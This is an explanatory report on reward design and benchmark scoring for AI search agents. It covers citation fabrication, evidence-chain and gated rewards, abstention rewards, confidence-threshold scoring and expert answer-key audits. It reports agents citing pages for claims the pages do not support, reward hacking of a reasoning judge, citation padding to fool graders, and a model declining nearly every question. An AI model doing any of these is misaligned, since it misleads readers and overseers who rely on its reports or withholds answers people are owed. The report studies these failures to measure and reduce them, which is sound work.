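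Over the same training, the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues call this the fabrication rate, although it includes true claims that the agent didn't cite. GPT-5.5 graded the claims, and its grades matched those of doctors on 91% of a sample of 300. The rate also rose in a model with 14 billion parameters, from 15.2% to 30.5%.

One question was about a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had survived a heart attack. The agent retrieved a single guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then added from memory that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths, but only a 14% reduction in major events. The attempt would earn full marks, even though a doctor who believed the summary would overestimate the reduction in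 major events almost threefold.

To test whether the agent used what it retrieved, Chen and colleagues replaced its documents with ones retrieved for other questions. It still answered 69.4% of 800 questions correctly, and 67.8% when the searches returned nothing. They report that the irrelevant documents lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. The exact drop is uncertain because the normal scores match the averages on the four full benchmarks and don't come from the same 800 questions. But the agent was clearly answering mostly from memory, since it got about two thirds of the questions right with no evidence.

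When an agent answers from memory but cites documents, the citations give readers the impression that the answer came from those documents. Someone who wants to check the answer will follow links that had little to do with how the agent reached it. Answering from memory isn't a fault in itself, and ignoring irrelevant documents is sensible.

### What preference votes reward

When questions have no single right answer, developers often ask people to vote between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 12,652 such votes from the public between March and May 2025. Visitors asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for one. The 13 models, which included versions of GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

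Miroyan and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of length on the study's normalised scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, and one extra unit of citations would raise it to about 55%.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of claims with supporting citations and 0.27 for the number with irrelevant citations. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence people. However, both counts also rise when an answer makes more claims, so voters may have liked fuller answers rather than the links. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were to related pages,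 but the claims inferred from them went slightly too far.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar vote in which researchers compared answers about scientific literature. The number of citations mattered less to them than to voters in *Search Arena*, and they preferred citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. One that spread its citations over more sources was 1.8 points more likely to win, though a wider spread doesn't show that the sources are independent.

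Language models are cheaper judges than researchers, but they may be swayed by different features. Hou and colleagues had four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, judge the same pairs without access to the sources. All four favoured a wider spread of sources more strongly than the researchers did.

In a second, smaller data set, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Random wrong years in the past reduced their preference more than years in the future, even though future years are obviously wrong. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced their preference by only 2 to 4 points, although this change would cause the most trouble for a reader trying to open the sources.

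None of these studies trained a model on the public's votes. But a reward model that learned to predict those votes could give higher scores to answers with irrelevant citations, and training an agent on those scores would then reward it for adding such citations.

### Rewarding a chain of evidence

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for showing that the evidence supports its answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, where each rubric is one fact that the agent must establish to reach the answer.

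One training question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that raises money for three health organisations and lead to the road through a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, a bus station and a highway. An agent trained with an outcome reward found the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, from the last few clues alone. It never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and at one point considered Ottawa and St. Paul as possibilities.

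The reward for evidence is designed to expose such gaps:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent must identify.
2. A judge model looks in the agent's final response for the name of each one. A fact stays in the running only if the response names everything in it.
3. The judge reads what the agent retrieved from its cited pages and decides whether it supports each remaining fact.
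4. A program links facts that mention the same person, place or thing, and counts only those connected to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The last step prevents an agent from earning credit for a well-documented charity and hospital that have nothing to do with its answer. The share of facts that pass every step is then divided by the highest share in the group, which gives *R*ᵣ. With *R*ₒ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

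*R = (1 − α)R*ₒ *+ αR*ₒ*R*ᵣ

Zhang and colleagues set α, the weight on evidence, to 0.3. A correct answer that establishes all of five facts earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Another correct answer in the group that establishes two of the five earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. The table compares the advantages in a group of three attempts.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Mixed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
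| Correct, 5 of 5 facts | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Correct, 2 of 5 facts | 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.39 |

The poorly supported answer still has a positive advantage, so training still encourages it, but less strongly. The effect is much stronger on questions that the agent usually gets right. In a group with just the two correct attempts, the outcome reward would score both the same, so the agent would learn nothing from them. The mixed reward would give the better supported answer an advantage of +1 and the poorly supported one −1, so training would discourage the poorly supported answer.

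Because scores are relative to the group, an answer that establishes only two of five facts still earns the full score of 1 if no other attempt does better. The reward therefore encourages an agent to improve on its own best evidence but doesn't set a minimum standard.

### What the mixed reward changed

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 questions. They tested the models on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. During training, each attempt could contain at most 64,000 tokens (pieces of words), including everything the agent read. They tested the models with that limit and with a limit of 128,000. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

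| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Then outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then mixed reward | 17.9% | 24.8% |

With the outcome reward, the agent improved within the token limit used in training, but extra tokens added only 2.9 points, compared with 8.3 before reinforcement learning and 6.9 with the mixed reward. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 1.6 points lower than the model before reinforcement learning, though this drop could be due to chance. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 5.9-point gap between the two rewards.

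The number of searches and page visits may explain this. Under both rewards, it fell early in training as the agents learned to stay within the limit. It then kept rising under the mixed reward, but rose only slightly under the outcome reward before falling again.

Training with the mixed reward also improved the evidence, but not by much. On BrowseComp questions that every agent answered correctly, each answer required about ten facts. The agent connected 4.5 of them to its answer before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training with the outcome reward and 5.2 after training with the mixed reward, which still left about half unproven.

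The reward can also encourage an agent to cite a source for more than it supports. One question was about a spy who had accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent trained with the mixed reward found an article in which an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. The agent noted the difference in its reasoning, then wrote "but we can cite that". Zhang and colleagues present this attempt as a fully verified solution. The final answer was right, but the cited article didn't show that the spy had revealed himself to the officers.

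In tests with the smaller model at 128,000 tokens, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1% without the check that the facts connect to the answer, and to 13.3% when wrong answers could also earn credit for evidence. That credit can mislead the agent. Suppose that out of eight attempts, one is correct and earns 1, one is wrong but well supported and earns 0.3, and six reach the token limit and earn 0. The average is 0.16, so the wrong answer scores above average and training encourages it.

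Agents could try to earn the reward by citation padding, which means citing many pages in the hope that one supports the claim. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so each extra page can only help. Zhang and colleagues therefore pass at most 20 cited pages to the judge. On the BrowseComp questions above, the agents cited only about four on average, so there was little sign of padding. Pooling the pages also means that an agent gets credit even if it puts the link beside the wrong sentence, where it doesn't help a reader check the claim. One page is enough for each fact, so the reward doesn't encourage cross-checking.

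In a small manual review, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right about 125 of 128 names and 156 of 164 facts. At that rate, if errors on separate facts were independent, it would misjudge at least one fact in about 40% of answers with ten facts. The ten attempts in the review also came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how accurate the judge is once an agent has spent thousands of attempts learning what the judge accepts.

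Judging also takes a lot of work. Training one model produces about 54,000 attempts, with eight attempts per question and three passes through the data. Most attempts need two judgements in addition to the test of the final answer, and one of those judgements requires the judge to read several web pages.

The method also relies on artificial questions. A program wrote them by following links between facts in a database and disguising the names, so each question lists everything the agent must establish. But if someone asks whether a medicine is safe for them, the important facts, such as their other medicines, may not appear in the question.

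Zhang and colleagues found that the training also helped on open-ended research reports, where the larger model scored 42.0 with the mixed reward and 39.3 with the outcome reward. But the graders scored coverage, insight, readability and following instructions, not whether the citations supported the claims.

### Withholding credit for unsupported claims

Under the mixed reward, a correct answer with no evidence still earns 0.7. Chen and colleagues took a stricter approach with their medical agent. A small language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the documents cited for it. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, the agent gets no credit for a correct answer. The full reward is

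*R = gA + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1C*

Here *A* is 1 for a correct answer, and the gate *g* is 1 only if every claim passes. *F* is the average support score if every claim passes and −0.5 otherwise. *V* is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and *C* is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

An agent that makes three relevant searches and gives a correct answer with an average support score of 0.9 earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 1.61. If one claim fails, it earns −0.09. If the answer is wrong but every claim passes, it earns 0.61. The agent therefore earns more for a wrong answer with good evidence than for a correct answer with one unsupported claim, while under the mixed reward the order is reversed.

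This didn't make the agent less accurate. It answered 75.1% of questions correctly, compared with 74.6% under the outcome reward. The share of claims without a supporting citation fell from 31.8% to 4.7%. With only the gate removed, it was 12.8%. Crediting evidence for wrong answers may have done less harm here than in the BrowseComp experiment because most of the medical questions were multiple choice and the agent usually got them right. A typical group would have contained several correct attempts for training to favour.

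Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on 1,000 patient consultations. The outcome reward raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points out of 100 but hardly changed the safety score. With the gate, the safety score was 13.2 points higher than with the outcome reward.

An agent that depends more on its sources is also more exposed to bad ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, accuracy was 58.5% for the agent trained with the gate and 69.4% for the one trained with the outcome reward. They describe the gate-trained agent's larger drop as proof that it uses its evidence, which is reasonable. But such an agent might also follow a false document, as the agents that accepted the planted trade review did. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the replacement documents were irrelevant rather than false.

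The gate also allows citation padding. Each claim is scored by the cited document that supports it best, so adding citations can never lower the score. The penalty *C* is meant to prevent this, but it applies to searches rather than citations, so an agent could cite everything it had already retrieved for every claim without penalty. The fabrication rate doesn't detect padding either, because a claim passes if one cited document supports it.

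In a test on 200 pairs of claims and documents, the model that scored claims during training caught 84% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Chen and colleagues measured the results with a different model, GPT-5.5, so the improvement can't just reflect quirks of the scoring model.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind an answer

An agent can also fail to take in what it has just read, before it writes any citations. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examine the reasoning that search agents write between searches. They check whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after it uses the results properly, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

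Existing agents did worst on the second question. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, Search-R1 made proper use of its results 56% of the time, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another agent, DeSA-7B, did so only 16% of the time but answered almost as many questions correctly (42% compared with 43%).

Some of these failures may be omissions rather than mistakes. One version of Search-R1 often started its next search without writing anything about the previous results. The agent may still have used those results, since a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer.

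The team's training method, VERITAS, adds small rewards for reasoning to the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer earns 1, reasoning that properly uses the search results earns up to 0.05, and an answer that appears in the last piece of reasoning earns 0.02. VERITAS doesn't reward well-motivated searches, because the agents already did well on those.

To keep costs down, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on 24,000 verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples, while Claude agreed on 85.

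Adding only the reward for using the search results raised Search-R1's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three repeat runs averaged 44.4%. The share of reasoning that properly used the results rose from 61% to 70%. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to produce reasoning that this judge scores highly.

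The timing of the reasoning reward made a difference. When Zhou and colleagues used it from the start of training, the reasoning score reached 77%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To address it, they used only the outcome reward for the first pass through the data, then phased in the reasoning reward. An independent judge would be needed to tell whether the higher score reflected hacking or better reasoning that didn't lead to more right answers.

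VERITAS also doesn't test the links a reader would use. An agent could reason carefully from its documents and still answer without citing any of them.

### Rewarding an agent for declining

None of these rewards accounts for an agent that searches properly, finds too little and admits it. Under an outcome reward or the mixed reward, this agent earns 0, the same as one that guesses wrongly. A guess has some chance of earning more, so training favours guessing.

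A fixed reward for declining to answer, the obvious remedy, can make a model decline far too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. The model declined 99.9% of questions, although in principle it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right.

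Zhang, Fan and colleagues say the collapse happened because declining is much easier than searching. GRPO's rescaling of rewards probably contributed. If seven attempts in a group of eight are wrong and the other declines, the one that declines gets an advantage of about 2.6, whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.5. Even a tiny reward for declining can therefore have a large effect early in training, when most answers are wrong.

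The model didn't collapse if it had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model, but a fixed reward still made it decline many questions it could have answered. Zhang, Fan and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on difficulty. They first estimate the probability *p* that the agent answers each training question correctly, treating anything below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for declining is then

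*1 − p^γ*

The number γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value encourages answering. With γ = 0.2, declining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time, and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering becomes the better choice once *p* is above about 25%. If the agent declines more often than these estimates predict, the reward for declining falls and can become negative.

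The table gives results per 1,000 questions, averaged over three benchmarks, for the model that had first learned by imitation.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Based on difficulty, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |

Compared with no reward for declining, the reward based on difficulty led to 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones, raising the share of attempted answers that were correct from 56% to 66%. That trade is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 15% of the benefit from a right one. The reward based on difficulty also produced 41 more right answers than the fixed reward, with almost the same number of wrong ones.

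The reward depends on how hard the question was before training, not on what the agent found. If a search fails on a normally easy question, declining earns little, so the agent does better to answer from memory. On difficult subjects, it learns to decline more often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that people could therefore get fewer answers about cultures and languages where the model has less knowledge. Estimating *p* also takes extra computation, because the agent has to attempt the training questions before this stage of training begins.

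Developers can also change how they score tests so that guessing no longer pays, which doesn't require a new training reward.

### Building checks into the training examples

Developers can show an agent examples of checking instead of changing the reward. In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) build an agent on Qwen3-8B and add verification to its training questions, the example searches it imitates, and the way it works once trained.

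To create the questions, one model writes clues that point to a chosen answer, and a second model searches for anything else that fits them. If it finds something, a third model adds a clue to rule that out, for up to ten rounds. This matters because any reward based on correct answers would penalize an agent for finding a second valid answer. A manual review of 100 finished questions found some, but fewer than 10%, with an answer that clearly didn't match.

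For the example searches, one model divides the task, another searches, and a third independently checks each result and the final answer. If a check fails, the models redo that step, so the example includes both the mistake and the correction.

StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for a model with 32 billion parameters. When the model gets an answer wrong, the developers ask it to reflect and try again, up to three times. They keep the attempts that eventually succeed as training examples and delete phrases such as "according to user hints", so that the correction looks spontaneous. But the model reconsidered because it was told to, after its answer was compared with the correct one. An agent in everyday use gets no such signal, so these examples may teach it to correct errors but not to recognize when it might have made one.

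Zhu, Jia and colleagues measured what each addition contributed. The table gives accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions and on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. The comparisons use different starting models, so the gains can't be added together.

| Addition | BrowseComp, before and after | GAIA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the training questions | 14.2% → 13.8% | 55.3% → 57.6% |
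| Examples that include checking | 13.8% → 14.5% | 57.6% → 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | 16.5% → 17.3% | 59.2% → 61.2% |
| Restarting when a search stalls | 17.3% → 23.7% | 61.2% → 61.5% |
| Also checking answers during use | 23.7% → 32.3% | 61.5% → 69.9% |

The first three changes on BrowseComp are too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 questions. The large gains came from changing how the finished agent works. It clears its notes and starts again when it gets stuck. It also checks each answer it proposes, can then look for others, and compares all the candidates at the end. Checking can work better than solving because these questions are hard to answer but fairly easy to test. Many people might fit one clue about a spy, but once the agent has a name, it can look up whether that person fits the other clues.

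Some of the gain may come simply from doing more work, since the agent can make up to 600 searches and other tool calls per question. The agent also does its own checking, so it may accept the same misleading page twice. Zhu, Jia and colleagues measured only whether the final answers were correct, so the results don't show whether checking also led to better citations.

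## Scoring rules that favour checking over guessing

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently, because developers tune models to do well on such tests. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

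### Why guessing pays

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about Kalai's birthday, which asked for the date only if the model knew it. DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under the usual scoring, guessing is the best strategy, since a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and declining has none. A model that admits when it is unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

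Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, just as it doesn't with an outcome reward in training. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that special tests for false statements will help much, because a model that learned to decline would gain points on those few tests and lose them on all the others.

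### Making errors cost points

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

The expected score is zero when *p* equals *t*, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should decline, because it would lose 0.6 points on average. At *t* = 0.9 an error loses 9 points, and at *t* = 0 it loses none, as in the usual scoring.

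The penalty also makes checking worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and can run a check that reliably shows whether the answer is right, but doesn't supply a better one. Under the usual scoring, the model averages 0.6 points with or without the check, because discovering an error earns nothing. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, it would decline without the check and score 0. With the check, it would answer only when right and average 0.6. The check adds 0.3 points for a model that is 90% sure, and it adds the most, 0.75 points, for one that is exactly 75% sure.

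Some school exams already deduct points for errors, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, as these exams do. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the question states it.

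The rule only works as well as the model's estimate of its own confidence. A search agent that has just read a planted false document may be 95% sure of a wrong answer, so a possible loss of 3 points gives it no reason to stop.

Kalai and colleagues would add penalties for wrong answers to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) thinks the problem of rewarding guesses is clearest for factual knowledge, and points out that in coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful. This disagreement matters less if someone will run the code before relying on it, because a failed attempt then does little harm and a low confidence threshold for answering would suit the task.

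### Restraint without sources

Artificial Analysis penalises errors in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

*wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

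The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November 2026 rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

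A model with a hallucination rate of 59% can get far fewer than 59% of questions wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. The table shows each model's share of wrong answers, derived from the firm's published figures, and how the model would score under three penalties.

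| Model | Right | Wrong | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 leads when the penalty for an error is zero or one point, roughly ties with Carbon at three points, and falls well behind both Gemini models at nine. Rounding in the published figures could move the scores in the last column by several points, but not enough to change their order. The models might also have declined to answer more often if the questions had stated a larger penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because otherwise the best model depends on a penalty that the models could not adjust to.

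The hallucination rate is a poor target on its own, because a model can lower it by declining every question. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Knowing more can also raise the rate. If Fable 5.2 gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the nine questions it declined, its rate rises to 12/20, or 60%.

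This could affect the firm's main ranking, which gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If non-hallucination is 100 minus the hallucination rate, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points to Fable 5.2's overall score through accuracy but subtract 0.14 through non-hallucination.

Companies may also use the same name for different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which was changed to 2% the same afternoon. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for that model at maximum effort. The large gap suggests that the two tests count different things.

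AA-Omniscience measures whether a model refrains from guessing when it has no sources to consult. It doesn't show whether a model that declines to answer would search well if it could, or accept the first page it found. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, comes closer to testing verification. It compares an agent's work with the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit if the work contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

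### When the answer key is wrong

Penalties for errors are fair only if the answer key is right, and even experts struggle to produce a reliable one for long research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had doctoral-level specialists judge sentences from AI-written reports on questions in fields where they had published research. Each specialist chose the reports they felt most confident about.

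The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the sentences and made 120 of them false, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a qualification. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, making 56 mistakes. Only 23 test claims were true, so the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the false ones. Someone who marked every test claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The 60.8% therefore measures how well experts spot planted errors, and they might do better on ordinary reports, where most claims are true.

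Huang and colleagues respond by letting the answer key change, in a process they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A checking agent gives a verdict on each claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor compares this case with the reasons for the current label, and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The benchmark adopts the accepted changes and then scores the agent against the revised labels.

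Specialists first labelled the claims on their own, then audited three agents one after another. The second and third agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's checker. All three ran on OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

| Round | Checking agent | Accuracy on test claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
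| 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first audit, the specialists did more than defer to the agent. They accepted its correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. Together they did better than either would have alone (the agent would have scored about 73%).

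The auditors followed wrong AI answers much less often than people in other experiments did, but they had advantages that ordinary readers lack. They knew the subject, had already formed a view, saw the reasons on both sides and needed to pass hidden tests to earn their full pay. The study also doesn't separate the effect of auditing from the effect of better agents, because each round used a stronger agent.

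The method's main weakness is that it stops reviewing a claim once the specialist and the first agent agree. In 16 cases both were wrong, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Only a later agent that disagreed could bring those claims back for review. If two checkers relied on the same misleading source, an error could stay in the answer key indefinitely.

The labels may also come to favour the agents that helped write them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, while the best competing checker scored 69.1%. But DeepFact-Eval had proposed changes to the labels in two of the three audits, so some of its lead could come from agreement with its own earlier verdicts. Huang and colleagues recognise the risk of tuning the benchmark to its challengers, and plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

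Auditing takes a lot of expert time, though less than the first round of labelling. Building the benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work. Auditing every disagreement may not be necessary. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round still brought accuracy to 89.5% by the end.

### What each score misses

A score can reward an agent that has checked very little, even when the answer key is perfect. Each of the four kinds of score below allows this in a different way.

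| Score | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right answers | Lucky guesses, and right answers that the reader can't trace to any evidence |
| Citation support | Claims that match the cited page | False pages, several copies of one source, and claims with no citation |
| Evidence use | Conclusions that follow from what the agent found | Records that the agent never looked for, and false documents that it followed faithfully |
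| Search effort | More searches, pages or sources | Whether any of them could have changed the answer |

Combining scores in a test closes some of these gaps. If an answer must be both correct and well supported, an agent can't earn full marks by guessing or by accurately citing a false page. The six-layer grounding score also accounts for independence and conflict between sources, and paired tests with a misleading document show whether an agent uses contrary evidence. None of these scores measures whether the agent did a sensible amount of checking for the question.

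### Why counting searches fails

If a score rewards diligence by counting searches or sources, an agent can raise it without learning anything, by padding its citations or repeating a search in slightly different words. This looks like care to a reader, and the agent isn't penalised for it if the score ignores the time and computation that searching takes.

Agents that perform about equally well can also differ widely in effort. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% on a test of reading scientific images, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. A score based on the number of tool calls would put Sonnet far ahead.

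Huang and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-Researcher, one of the competing checkers, a larger search budget. The cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28, but accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. A cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval, which checks related claims in groups of ten, reached 76.3% for $0.21 per claim. It generates specific follow-up questions about each document, so how a checker uses its budget may matter more than how large the budget is.

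To judge how an agent spent its effort, a grader needs a record of what it did. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or records of individual runs needed to reproduce a result. Code alone doesn't show which of many attempts produced the result or what the agent checked along the way.

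### Scoring effort in proportion to stakes

A better score would subtract points for effort and penalise errors according to the stakes. An agent would then earn nothing just for searching, but would score higher when a search prevented a serious mistake. This turns the rule for when to check, *p × d × L > c*, into a test score.

Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each answer, and a check that reliably exposes errors costs 0.1 points. If an error costs 1 point, checking saves an average of 0.05 points, so the agent should answer at once. If an error costs 9 points, checking saves 0.45, so it should check. A test could ask similar questions with each penalty and add the average scores:

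| Strategy | Error costs 1 | Error costs 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Always check | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Check only when an error costs 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.75 |

The agent that adjusts to the stakes narrowly scores highest. Its lead over the agent that always checks would grow if the test included more low-stakes questions or a larger penalty for checking.

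Such a test is practical where the designers set the odds and costs themselves, as Chu and Huang did in their scenarios. On the open web, nobody knows in advance how likely a search is to expose an error. Testers could estimate this by running the same question many times with and without the search, but that would make the test many times more expensive. They would also have to measure money, waiting time and errors in the same units.

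Setting the stakes is even harder. People who ask about the dose of a medicine seldom explain what would happen if the answer were wrong, so an agent has to infer this from the question. A benchmark would need its own estimate of the harm to score that inference, and experts could get the estimate wrong, as they did with the research claims. The audit method could also help here if the benchmark recorded the reasons for each estimate and let others challenge them.
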